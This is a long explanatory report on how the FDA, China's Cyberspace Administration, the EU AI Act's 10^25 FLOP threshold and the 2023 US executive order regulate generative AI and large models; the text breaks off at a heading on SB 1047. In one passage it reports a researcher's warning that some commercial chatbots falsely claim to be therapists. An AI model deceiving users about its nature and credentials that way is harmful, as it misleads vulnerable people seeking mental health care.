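A device maker may have very limited control over another company's model, and FDA warned in its 2024 briefing that changes in the model's data could affect the device's intended use or bias its performance. The maker can't describe an update in advance if another company decides what goes into it. It also may not know what data the model was trained on, so it can't be sure that the data didn't include its test questions. The maker could control the timing of updates by running its own copy of an open-weight model, but that would not reveal what was in the training data.

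None of this rules out every use of a general model. Aidoc, a medical imaging company, got clearance in January and February 2026 for two tools that pick out urgent CT scans. Innolitics' *Foundation Models in AI SaMD* lists both as explicitly "foundation model-based". But a triage tool has a narrow job that its maker can test, however broad the underlying model, while a health chatbot gives users access to much more of what the model can do.

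### Generative AI at FDA, 2024 to 2026

FDA's list had 1,614 AI devices in September 2026, up from 1,451 a year earlier, and none used generative AI or ran on a large language model, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. The list alone is weak evidence, because FDA compiles it mainly by searching public summaries for AI-related terms and warns that it is not comprehensive. But a health department spokesperson also told the trade publication MedTech Dive that FDA had not yet authorised a generative AI device.

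FDA has given several generative tools "breakthrough" designation, which speeds up development and review but does not permit sale. A patient-facing application from RecovryAI received it in March 2026, and Harrison.ai's software for drafting radiology reports received it in November, according to the company's announcement, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026).

A language model can also reach patients under FDA oversight without premarket authorisation. The agency's TEMPO pilot exempts participants from that requirement while they collect data from real use. One participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy through an AI voice agent. Innolitics describes Limbic's product Unpacked as a clinical reasoning and safety layer around a general-purpose language model.

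FDA's outside advisers on digital health discussed generative AI devices in November 2024 and again a year later, when they considered mental health. At the later meeting, AI ethics researcher William Agnew warned that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists. MedTech Dive cites a study in which nearly a quarter of language model users reported using one for mental health.

Whether FDA regulates such a chatbot depends on its *intended use*, the US counterpart of the EU's intended purpose. FDA intends to oversee software that gives patients a diagnosis or treatment recommendation based on their own details. It also intends to oversee much of the software that does this for doctors, although Congress has exempted some limited decision-support tools. A general chatbot can give the same advice when someone types in their symptoms, but its developer can say that it is not for medical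 use, and commercial chatbots do not currently fall under FDA review. Patients can therefore still use language models for medical advice even though FDA has authorised none. The lack of an authorised model may also push companies away from regulated uses. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that many are keeping to administrative tools until FDA clarifies its requirements, because "no one really wants to be the guinea pig".

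In August 2026 FDA published another discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Under its approach, FDA would rate a device by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Since testers cannot try every input, FDA suggests assessing a device's competence somewhat as medicine assesses doctors, through exams, supervision and public reporting. FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards.

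This is more realistic for open-ended software than a list of planned changes, but exam results apply only to the model tested. If the supplier replaces the model, the device maker needs to find out and test again. FDA therefore asks how contracts and technical controls could help makers detect such updates. It also suggests that model developers voluntarily file confidential information with the agency for device makers to cite in their applications. This resembles the EU's requirement that model developers supply documentation, except that a US developer could decline.

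The paper is not even draft guidance. Comments closed on 19 October, and FDA received hundreds, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years, and notes that FDA did not address which generative functions count as devices. FDA's rules allow it to infer intended use from a product's design and the circumstances of its distribution, as well as from the maker's statements. That might give it some room to regulate general chatbots, much as the Commission's draft guidelines try to do in the EU. Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health, which would mean giving up intended use as the trigger for oversight.

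## China's separate rules for each new AI technology

China has no general AI statute like the EU's. Its regulators have instead issued separate rules for each AI technology that became popular, adding to the earlier ones each time. They don't have to predict what AI will do in ten years, but they can still misjudge what it does now. For example, a draft on generative AI from April 2023 imposed duties that no language model developer could have met.

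### From recommendation feeds to companion chatbots

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, leads this work and usually issues the rules jointly with other government bodies. Four of the main sets followed this timetable:

| Rules on | Draft | Date of final text | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | August 2021 | 31 December 2021 | 1 March 2022 |
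| Deep synthesis | 28 January 2022 | 25 November 2022 | 10 January 2023 |
| Generative AI | 11 April 2023 | 10 July 2023 | 15 August 2023 |
| Human-like AI services | 27 December 2025 | 10 April 2026 | 15 July 2026 |

The first set of rules, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Internet Information Service Algorithm Recommendation Management Regulations* (2021), covers the algorithms behind news feeds, short-video apps, search engines and online shops. Companies must let users turn off personalised recommendations. If an algorithm could sway public opinion, the company must also file it with the regulator (解, 任 and 周, *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, 2026).

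*Deep synthesis* is the Chinese legal term for AI that generates or edits text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes. CAC dated its order on deep synthesis five days before OpenAI launched ChatGPT but did not post the text on its website until 11 December 2022, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China seeks to regulate deep synthesis services and technology* (2023). CAC had already approved the wording on 3 November, so ChatGPT can hardly have influenced it. The definition still included "question-and-answer dialogues", as translated in AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), so the rules applied to chatbots from the day they took effect.

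Under these rules, a provider must label text from services that imitate a human writer or speaker if the text might mislead the public. This duty has held up as models improved because it doesn't depend on how good the text is, and more convincing text makes a label more useful. But the rules barely covered how a company should train a chatbot, beyond requiring it to keep the training data secure and follow privacy law.

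The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) tried to fill that gap with draft rules on generative AI in April 2023. It took comments until 10 May and approved a revised text less than two weeks later, on 23 May. The approved rules, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), are usually called the Interim Measures in English.

Two further sets of rules followed. In March 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China and three other bodies issued *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which deals only with labelling. The 2026 rules on human-like services cover AI that simulates a personality and offers continuing emotional interaction, such as a virtual friend. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), the main duties are that providers may not offer virtual partners to minors, must contact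 a guardian or emergency contact when they detect a threat to a user's life, and must show dependent users a reminder after every two hours of continuous use.

### The April 2023 draft and the final text

Three duties in the draft depended directly on what generative models can do. The comparison below uses the translations in DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) and AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023):

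| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Content "shall be true and accurate" | Providers take effective measures to increase accuracy and reliability, according to the type of service |
| Training data: lawfulness | Providers answer for the legality of their sources, and the data contain nothing that infringes intellectual property | Providers use data and base models from lawful sources and do not infringe intellectual property |
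| Training data: accuracy | Providers can ensure that the data are true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Bad outputs | Providers filter them and, within three months, prevent a repeat by further training or similar methods | Providers promptly stop and remove illegal content, correct the problem by further training or similar methods, and report it |

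The CAC kept the duty to use lawful data almost intact. It now required providers to work toward accuracy rather than guarantee it. It also removed the three-month deadline and the requirement to prevent a bad output from recurring.

The draft's clauses would have been even harder to meet together. The three-month deadline applied to any output that broke the rules, and the rules required output to be true. If a chatbot gave the wrong year for a battle and a user reported it, the provider would have had three months to make sure the mistake never happened again. The final clause applies only to illegal content. That can include false statements, because the Interim Measures still prohibit "fake and harmful information" that other laws forbid, but it would not normally include a simple factual error.

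### Why no developer could have met the draft's duties

A language model writes by choosing likely words, and a likely sentence can be false. Training on accurate text doesn't solve this, because a model can combine two true statements into a false one. Its training data also stop at some date, so an answer that was true then may be false when a user reads it.

Developers also could not guarantee that the data was accurate. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, one person reading nonstop would need about 90,000 years to get through the 15.6 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3.1 405B. Developers filter text with software instead, but filters make mistakes. It is also unclear what accuracy would mean for a novel or a political speech. A developer that kept only verified facts would have trouble meeting the same clause's requirement that the data be diverse.

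The retraining duty is the clearest example of a duty nobody could perform. Suppose a chatbot tells a user that a financially sound bank is about to fail, and the user reports it. The developer fine-tunes the model on the correct answer, but this changes weights that the model also uses for other answers, so the developer has to check that nothing else has become worse. The developer then has to show that the false claim will not come back when someone asks in another language or requests a short story about the bank.

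Testing cannot show this. If the retrained model still repeats the claim once in every 10,000 relevant questions, a tester who asks 1,000 of them has about a 90% chance of seeing no failures. The tester would need roughly 30,000 answers without a failure to be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 10,000. Even at that rate, about ten people would see the claim if a rumour led 100,000 to ask about the bank. A filter could catch the obvious wordings, but it would miss some paraphrases and block some accurate answers.

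The drafters seem to have assumed that a chatbot's output is like an article or a post. The draft held the provider responsible, as the producer, for whatever its model generated. A website can check an article before publishing it, and a deleted post stays deleted unless someone uploads it again. But a chatbot composes each answer when a user asks, so the provider has no stored text to check or delete. The draft's definition of generative AI also covered rule-based systems, and a company whose chatbot gave only scripted replies might have complied, but few people would have wanted to use it.

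Every provider would have been in breach of the duties from its first day. CAC may never have meant them literally and might have punished only careless companies, but officials would then have chosen whom to punish.

CAC seems to have changed the draft partly to make the rules feasible and partly to make them lighter in general. During the consultation, the law firm Han Kun (2023) warned that the draft might pose practical challenges. But CAC also dropped requirements that companies could have met, such as checking users' real identities, and removed the draft's fines of up to 100,000 yuan. Mark (2023), in *China Publishes Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, found the final version more supportive of the technology in tone.

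### Short rules that accumulate

Each set of rules covers one technology or type of service and goes through one round of public comment. CAC labelled both the generative AI rules and the human-like AI rules "interim", but the label has little legal effect. The 2023 generative AI rules have a start date but no end date, and they remain in force more than three years later.

China's generative AI rules went from draft to taking effect in about four months, while the EU's AI Act took more than three years. This comparison makes China look somewhat better than it should, because its ministries can issue such rules without a vote in a legislature and the EU's law covers far more. But a short gap between drafting and application leaves less time for assumptions about AI capabilities to go out of date.

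The technique also lets regulators apply lessons from one set of rules to the next. Under the 2026 rules, providers are expected to improve the diversity and safety of training data, but not to guarantee its accuracy. Drafts still overreach. The December 2025 draft on human-like services required a person to take over the conversation in high-risk situations, such as when a user expressed suicidal thoughts. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) reports that the final text replaced this with a softer duty to intervene and contact someone. Unlike the retraining duty, human takeover was possible, but it would have needed a very large staff. In both cases, consultation did more to correct the rules than their interim status did.

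China's AI rules overlap because each new set adds to the earlier ones without replacing them. Latham & Watkins point out that the provider of a companion chatbot, which is covered by the 2026 rules, must also comply with the three earlier sets. It has to file its algorithm under the first, label its output and verify users' identities under the second, and meet the training-data duties of the third. The deep synthesis, generative AI and human-like AI rules each require it to set up a complaints system. These duties mostly repeat one another, and the later texts often refer back to the earlier ones, so a company can usually satisfy them together. But the overlap can undo a concession. CAC took identity checks out of the generative AI rules in 2023, yet the deep synthesis rules, which also cover chatbots, still require them.

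Narrow rules are also hard to apply to general-purpose products. The 2026 rules exclude customer service, work assistants and education unless they involve continuing emotional interaction. A platform that lets users design their own characters can't easily tell in advance whether a user will treat a character as a tutor or as a boyfriend. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) reports that Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao, three major Chinese AI platforms, suspended their "agent" features around the time the rules took effect. *Are we human?* (Chen, 2026) describes the features that Doubao and Qwen disabled as humanlike custom agents. If the companies withdrew harmless characters along with the risky ones, the rules were over-inclusive in practice despite the exclusions in their text.

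### Official discretion and the missing statute

CAC replaced impossible duties with a requirement companies could meet, to take "effective measures", but officials now decide whether a company has done enough. Officials have similar discretion under the deep synthesis rules, which let them ask a provider to suspend user registration or other services if they find "larger information security risks". The rules do not define such risks. Both the deep synthesis rules and the Interim Measures require filings from services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", and neither defines that phrase.

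This flexibility helps when models change every few months, because officials don't have to amend the text to expect more of a company as better methods appear. But companies can't easily predict what officials will expect, and outsiders can't easily tell whether officials treat competitors alike.

CAC also has to rely on statutes that China passed for other purposes. *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评* (贾 and 龙, 2026) observes that regulators had to base the draft rules for human-like services on laws about matters such as cybersecurity and personal information, because China had no statute specifically on AI. The fines in the 2026 rules are small, with a maximum of 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) even when a violation endangers someone's life or health and causes harm. An order to stop the service is a much more serious threat to a large company.

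The separate rules also differ on who is responsible. The deep synthesis rules distinguish providers from the companies that give them technical support. The Interim Measures count anyone who offers a generative service, including through a programming interface, as a provider, so both a model's developer and a company that builds an app on the model may qualify. *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (董 and 汪, 2026) criticises the 2026 rules for leaving it unclear whom they regulate, and proposes different duties for direct and indirect providers. The EU had trouble with much the same division of knowledge in recruitment.

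Chinese legal scholars disagree about whether a comprehensive AI law would help. AI Safety in China counted three academic proposals for one by April 2026, including a 13-page "basic law" from Nanjing University that would leave the details to later regulations. Two articles in state media that month argued that a comprehensive law would be too rigid for such a fast-changing technology, and one of them also said conditions were "not ripe". In an interview excerpted in China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and Dai Xin of Peking University favoured targeted rules first and a comprehensive law once conditions allow. They also wanted to give some existing rules, such as those on algorithm registration, higher legal status so that they would be easier to enforce.

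The government seems to be moving towards a statute. On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, said China would speed up work on basic, comprehensive AI legislation, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). Wang also promised further rules for particular uses, so a statute would probably sit above the separate rules without replacing them.

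Agents give regulators a practical reason to want broader rules. The generative AI rules mainly concern content, so they are poorly suited to software that can delete a company's files or spend its money. An agent may fall under them because it also generates text, but a duty to remove illegal content would not help the company recover its files. In September 2026 the government issued version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which covers risks from agents (China Daily, *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary*, 2026). A standards body had proposed eight standards for agents that spring. If regulators follow their usual approach, the next step would be another set of interim rules.

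## The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations

In 2023, EU legislators put a threshold of 10^25 FLOP of training compute into the AI Act to pick out the few most advanced general-purpose models. They told the European Commission to keep the threshold current, whereas China's regulators write new rules when a new technology becomes popular. Epoch AI had identified 33 models above the EU threshold by mid-2025, and the Commission does not appear to have changed it.

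### How Article 51 works

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the bar should rise as those models improve. The Commission accepts in its July 2025 guidelines that the definition does not refer to a fixed level.

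A developer can't easily make that comparison for a model it hasn't trained yet, so Article 51(2) presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. This is a *rebuttable presumption*, a legal conclusion that stands unless the affected party shows otherwise.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Developers reserve chips long before a large training run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before the run begins. A company that plans to use 2 × 10^25 FLOP therefore has to notify before its model exists. If it plans to use 9 × 10^24 FLOP, it need not notify yet, but it must track its compute in case further training takes the model past the threshold.

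When it notifies the Commission, a provider can argue that its model is an exception and does not pose systemic risk. Normally it would try to show that the model is not among the most advanced, using benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training is unfinished. The Commission accepts such an argument only if it "manifestly" calls the presumption into question, and the heavier duties apply while the Commission decides. A provider can't avoid these duties by pointing to its safeguards, because the Commission considers that a well-protected model still poses the risk. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties end, but the provider must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

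The European Commission can also impose the heavier duties on a model below 10^25 by designating it, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The criteria in Annex XIII include the size of the model and its training data, its benchmark results and its number of users. In preliminary guidance on AI agents, the Commission has said that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive, which would let it designate a small model that is unusually good at acting by itself. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only for reasons that have arisen since the decision.

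Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the thresholds "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. The Commission does this by *delegated act*, a measure that changes non-essential parts of a law under powers the law gives the Commission. The Article gives two examples of relevant developments, better algorithms and more efficient hardware, which may call for opposite changes. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capabilities with less compute, so a regulator who wants to cover a fixed level of capability should lower the threshold. A regulator who wants to cover only the leading models should raise it as more efficient hardware makes large training runs cheaper and more common.

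### Why legislators chose 10^25

Legislators did not explain in the Act why they chose 10^25 over, say, 3 × 10^25. The reasons for using compute at all are clearer. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, points out that compute has tended to track capability and that a developer can estimate it before training. Outsiders such as cloud companies may also be able to verify it. And since compute costs money, a high threshold mostly affects companies that can afford to comply.

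The figure of 10^25 fits the frontier models of the time. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* identifies GPT-4, released in March 2023, as the first model at this scale, with an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP of training compute. By the time negotiators reached agreement that December, OpenAI had announced GPT-4 Turbo (2.2 × 10^25) and Google had announced Gemini 1.0 Ultra (5.0 × 10^25). The threshold therefore covered about three models from two companies. A third company, Inflection, had reported almost exactly 10^25 for Inflection-2. GPT-3, from 2020, used less than a thirtieth of the threshold amount.

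The threshold works only if the models trained with the most compute are also the most capable, and if 10^25 operations stays close to the size of the largest training runs. The first assumption has become less reliable as developers have found other ways to improve models. The second had failed by February 2025, six months before the duties applied, when xAI released Grok-3. Epoch estimates that Grok-3's training used 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, or 46 times the threshold.

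The threshold could have been expected to become outdated quickly. Epoch found that the training compute of notable models had grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010. At that rate, a threshold equal to the largest training run would be only a tenth of the largest run about a year and a half later. Legislators presumably expected this, since they gave the Commission the power to change the number.

### What counts as training compute

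In 2023 it was reasonably clear which compute a provider had to count, because most of it went into one long pre-training run. Developers now also merge the weights of several models, train small models on the answers of large ones, and use models to write training data. The European Commission therefore set a general rule in its guidelines that providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, and listed what they may leave out.

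| Compute spent on | Counted towards 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning the model | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including data later discarded | Yes |
| Training other models whose weights the developer merged into this one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that anyone can access | No |
| Testing the model | No |
| Experiments that only taught the staff something | No |
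| Training the stronger model whose outputs this one learned from | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during training | No |

The rule on discarded data can decide whether a model crosses the threshold. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP. It then spends 1.5 × 10^24 generating practice problems with worked solutions, keeps the best tenth, and uses another 9 × 10^23 to fine-tune the model on them. The total is 1.04 × 10^25, just over the threshold. If only the data it kept counted, the total would be about 9 × 10^24. The Commission counts everything on the grounds that the developer could not have found the best samples without generating the rest.

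The exclusion for stronger models has the opposite effect. In *distillation*, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If the stronger model took 10^26 FLOP to train and the new one took 5 × 10^24, including the compute used to generate the outputs, the new model stays below the threshold even though it inherits some of the stronger model's capabilities. Counting the stronger model's compute would also be difficult, because a developer that distils another company's model may not know how much compute that company used.

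The Commission also treats everything a provider does to its own model after the start of the large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, so a developer can't restart the count of operations by giving each update a new name. The count can only rise, so a model that began below the threshold may cross it a year after release.

### The lower line and the one-third rule

The Commission uses a lower threshold, now 10^23 FLOP, to indicate whether a model is general-purpose. Its consultation paper had suggested 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised the figure because several of the smaller models behind the first proposal came from academic groups and nonprofits that had trained them only for research, and it decided that such models were not representative of those the Act should cover. That may well be right, but it means the threshold partly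 reflects who trains models of a given size, not only what those models can do.

The final figure is roughly the compute that developers use to train a one-billion-parameter model on a large amount of data, and the Act's recitals mention a billion parameters as a sign of generality. When comparing a model with this figure, providers count only the compute that directly updates the model's weights. The criterion also depends on what a model generates, so models that play chess or predict the weather do not meet it, however much compute they use.

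The guidelines also cover companies that modify someone else's model. Treating everyone who fine-tunes a model as its provider would be excessive, but a large enough modification amounts to making a new model. Under the Commission's indicative rule, a company becomes a provider if its modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original model.

Training Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, a third of which is about 1.3 × 10^25. Fine-tuning all of the model's weights takes as much compute per token as pre-training did, so to exceed that allowance a company would have to train it on more than 5.2 trillion tokens, a third of what Meta used. The allowance is larger than the 10^25 FLOP that would bring a new model under the systemic-risk presumption.

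If a modifier doesn't know and can't estimate how much compute the original developer used, the limit becomes a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other general-purpose model. A company modifying a model of Llama's size could therefore face a limit four times stricter because the developer kept its figures secret.

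The Commission set the limit as a share of the original model's training compute to treat small and large models equally, because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more compute. It conceded that few modifications currently reach a third of the original compute. The Commission says in its published answers to common questions that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances. Their duties are then mostly to document their own changes and training data, but a company that passes the limit by modifying a systemic-risk model also takes on the systemic-risk duties.

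The one-third rule also assumes that modifications using more compute have a greater effect on risk. That is plausible for general ability, but much less so for safeguards, which a small amount of fine-tuning can often weaken. A company that weakened an open-weight model's safeguards this way would not normally become its provider under the rule.

### How many models have crossed the line

Many developers do not publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it. Epoch AI looked for models that might meet the threshold among recent releases from the largest developers, high scorers on common benchmarks, and the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face. Where it could, it calculated each model's compute from the number of parameters and the amount of training data, or from the hardware and the length of the training run. By mid-2025 it had identified 33 publicly disclosed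 models, from 12 developers, trained with at least 10^25 FLOP.

Epoch labels nine of these estimates high-precision, fourteen low-precision and ten speculative. Six of the estimates are between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25 operations, so a modest error could mean that the model is below the threshold. Epoch also listed 22 models that it believed to be below the threshold but could not confidently rule out.

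For some models, Epoch had to estimate training compute from benchmark scores. It used models with known compute to fit a curve relating compute to performance on each benchmark, then read off the compute that matched an undisclosed model's score. When Epoch tested this on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method is reasonable, but it means outsiders may have to measure a model's capability to estimate its compute, even though legislators chose compute partly because capability is hard to measure in advance.

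Epoch's total also differs from the number of models subject to the Act's systemic-risk duties. It includes models that may never have been available in the EU, one that was still in training (Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth), and video generators, which the Commission might not treat as general-purpose. It leaves out models that developers have not disclosed.

The pace of releases is easier to establish than the exact number of models above the threshold. Epoch found that developers released an average of about two such models a month during 2024. If releases had merely continued at that rate, there would be around 70 by December 2026.

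Epoch does not seem to have published a newer count, and secondary reports from spring 2026 are confusing. Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI May 2026* (2026) cites Epoch for a rise from 12 models to more than 30 in under two weeks. That rise can't be real, because Epoch had already counted more than 30 a year earlier. The 12 may be a count of developers that someone mistook for a count of models.

### Kumar and Manning's forecast to 2028

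In April 2025, Kumar and Manning forecast how many released models would exceed the threshold by the end of 2028 (*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). They projected the industry's total compute and then divided it among models of different sizes.

They first estimated how fast total compute would grow. Their data on notable models from 2017 to 2023 showed 6.3-fold growth a year, while a 2024 analysis of chip supply and AI investment gave 3.4-fold. They gave the lower figure three times as much weight, for a combined estimate of about 4.1-fold a year. They assumed that developers would spend 40% of this compute on training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest would go to experiments, running models and other uses.

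Kumar and Manning then divided the training compute among models of different sizes. In past data, models ten times as large as others received between 8 and 12.6 times as much compute in total. They assumed that this would continue, and that the largest run each year would use between 5% and 50% of all training compute. In 2023, for example, Gemini Ultra used 5 × 10^25 of a total of 1.35 × 10^26 FLOP, or 37%. Their simulation fills each size range with randomly chosen models until the compute for that range runs out, and then counts the models above each threshold.

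| Threshold | What the forecast counts | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | All models by the end of 2028 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | All models by the end of 2028 | 81 | 45 to 148 |
| A tenth of the largest run so far | New models each year, 2025 to 2028 | 14 to 16 | 6 to 35 |

The relative threshold gives a much steadier count because of how compute is divided among models of different sizes. If the models in one tenfold size range get ten times as much compute in total as those in the range below, and each model takes ten times as much to train, the two ranges contain about the same number of models. The range just below the largest run therefore contains a similar number every year. A fixed threshold covers another whole range each time the largest run grows tenfold, so more new models exceed it each year than the year before.

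The forecast depends on fairly subjective choices, such as the three-to-one weighting and the future share of compute for training. The data cover only notable models, so the totals are probably too low, especially for models far below the frontier. But the totals include Chinese models that may never reach the EU, and by 2028 many older models may no longer be on sale. Companies that modify other developers' models could add to the number of providers. As a result, 165 is a poor prediction of how many models the Commission will have to supervise. The contrast between the two kinds of threshold is more reliable, since it doesn't depend much on the exact growth rate.

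Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) used a different forecasting model, mainly for higher thresholds, and also found that the number of AI models above any fixed threshold grows at an increasing rate. Epoch concluded that regulators would have to either handle many qualifying models or raise the threshold over time.

### The dispute over changing the number

The case for raising the threshold starts from the Act's definition of systemic risk, which is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. A model with a fortieth of the largest model's compute is unlikely to be one of them. The experts who drafted the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act, took this view. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they said that they wrote the chapter for only about 5 to 15 providers,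 and that 10^25 may have been appropriate when the Act passed but might soon no longer be.

Erben and colleagues recommended something similar to the Joint Research Centre. They would use the threshold to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models and review it regularly, because improving algorithms make compute an increasingly unreliable measure of a model's capability. Their study does not represent the Commission's position. The relative threshold that Kumar and Manning tested would cover 14 to 16 new models a year, close to this target. But a provider would need to know the size of its competitors' largest training run, which those competitors may keep secret.

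The main argument against raising the threshold is that a model doesn't become safer because a rival trains a larger one. If GPT-4's capabilities justified safety evaluations in 2023, the same capabilities would seem to justify them in 2026. Algorithms have also improved, so a developer can probably train a more capable model with 10^25 FLOP now than OpenAI could then. On this view, the threshold should stay where it is or fall.

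This is a serious argument about risk, but it fits the text of the Act badly. Legislators chose to define systemic risk by comparing each model with the best available, rather than by whether it can do something specific, such as help someone build a weapon. As long as that definition stands, the Commission has a stronger legal case for raising the threshold than for lowering it. If it raised the threshold, it could still designate smaller models that turn out to be dangerous, but only if their capabilities or impact were equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

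Keeping the threshold at 10^25 makes the rebuttal procedure more important. Suppose a European company finishes a model in late 2026 that took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and performs about as well as GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. The company must notify the Commission and comply with the systemic-risk duties from the start. It can make a good case that the model is far from the frontier, and the guidelines allow the Commission to consider how far a model's compute exceeds the threshold. But the company has to assemble the evidence, and the Commission has to assess it and give reasons for its decision. The Act reserves rebuttal for exceptional cases, and the procedure would work poorly if most models just above the threshold needed it.

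*EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reports that an internal Commission note from February, seen by the news service MLex, listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. The top priority was a measure on enforcement procedures for general-purpose models. Work on the criteria for systemic risk ranked lower, though it was unclear whether this meant postponing it beyond 2026. If the Commission changed the threshold without revising those criteria, the underlying test that the threshold serves as a shortcut for would remain as vague as before.

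Bertuzzi (2026) reported for MLex, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that by April experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold. He expected tens of models to exceed it in the coming months. He also saw a conflict between keeping the rules current and keeping them predictable. A company planning a training run needs to know which duties will apply when it finishes, and changing the threshold every year makes this harder.

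Enforcement began on 2 August 2026 with no confirmed change to the threshold. The European Commission can now demand information, access models to evaluate them and require providers to reduce risks. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The Commission has adopted an implementing regulation on how it will evaluate models, choose independent experts and conduct proceedings that may lead to a fine. This regulation covers much of what was at the top of the February list.

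No Commission publication up to early December 2026 appears to confirm a delegated act changing the threshold or the designation of any model under Annex XIII. The 10^25 threshold therefore still applies, and providers whose models are only slightly above it have to notify the Commission and then argue that those models should not be classified as posing systemic risk.

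## The US threshold of 10^26 operations

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that set a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold EU negotiators chose that December. The order lasted less than fifteen months, but laws in California and New York and a federal bill of July 2026 use the same figure. GPT-4, the largest model known when Biden signed the order, was trained with about a fifth of that amount. The leading models of late 2026 were probably trained with about ten times the threshold, or more.

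### The 2023 executive order

The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from companies for national defence. A company developing a "dual-use foundation model" had to tell the federal government about its training plans, how it protected the model's weights and how the model performed in safety tests. The order did not stop anyone from training or releasing a model.

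The order's definition of a dual-use foundation model was mostly about capability. The model had to perform well at tasks that seriously threatened security, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon, or be easy to modify to do so. Like the EU's later capability test, this was hard to apply before training, so the order required the Commerce Department to write and update technical conditions for reporting, and set interim thresholds. Companies had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genes and proteins. A rule that counted only floating-point operations would have been easy to avoid, because chips can also do much of this arithmetic in whole numbers.

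A separate duty covered anyone with a computing cluster that could in theory perform more than 10^20 operations a second. At full speed, a cluster of that size would need about twelve days to reach 10^26 operations.

The two thresholds for models rested on different assumptions. In setting the general threshold, the drafters in effect treated every model then on the market as safe enough to leave alone and the next generation as worth watching. If training compute grew at Epoch AI's estimated average of 4.4-fold a year, a model with five times GPT-4's compute would have arrived in about spring 2024. For the biological threshold, the drafters assumed that a specialised model could be dangerous with a thousandth of the compute. This threshold also covered models that already existed. Epoch estimated that xTrimoPGLM, a Chinese protein model from 2023, had used about 6 × 10^23 operations, and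 in June 2024 the US company EvolutionaryScale reported 1.07 × 10^24 for its protein model ESM3.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required quarterly reports and kept the 10^26 threshold. The rule never became final because President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Four weeks later xAI released Grok-3, which seems to have been the first model above the threshold, at an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 operations. The order had also required companies to report planned or ongoing training, so the government may have received reports about Grok-3 or other large runs. But going by outside estimates, no model above the threshold was released publicly while the order was in force.

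### SB 1047 and the veto

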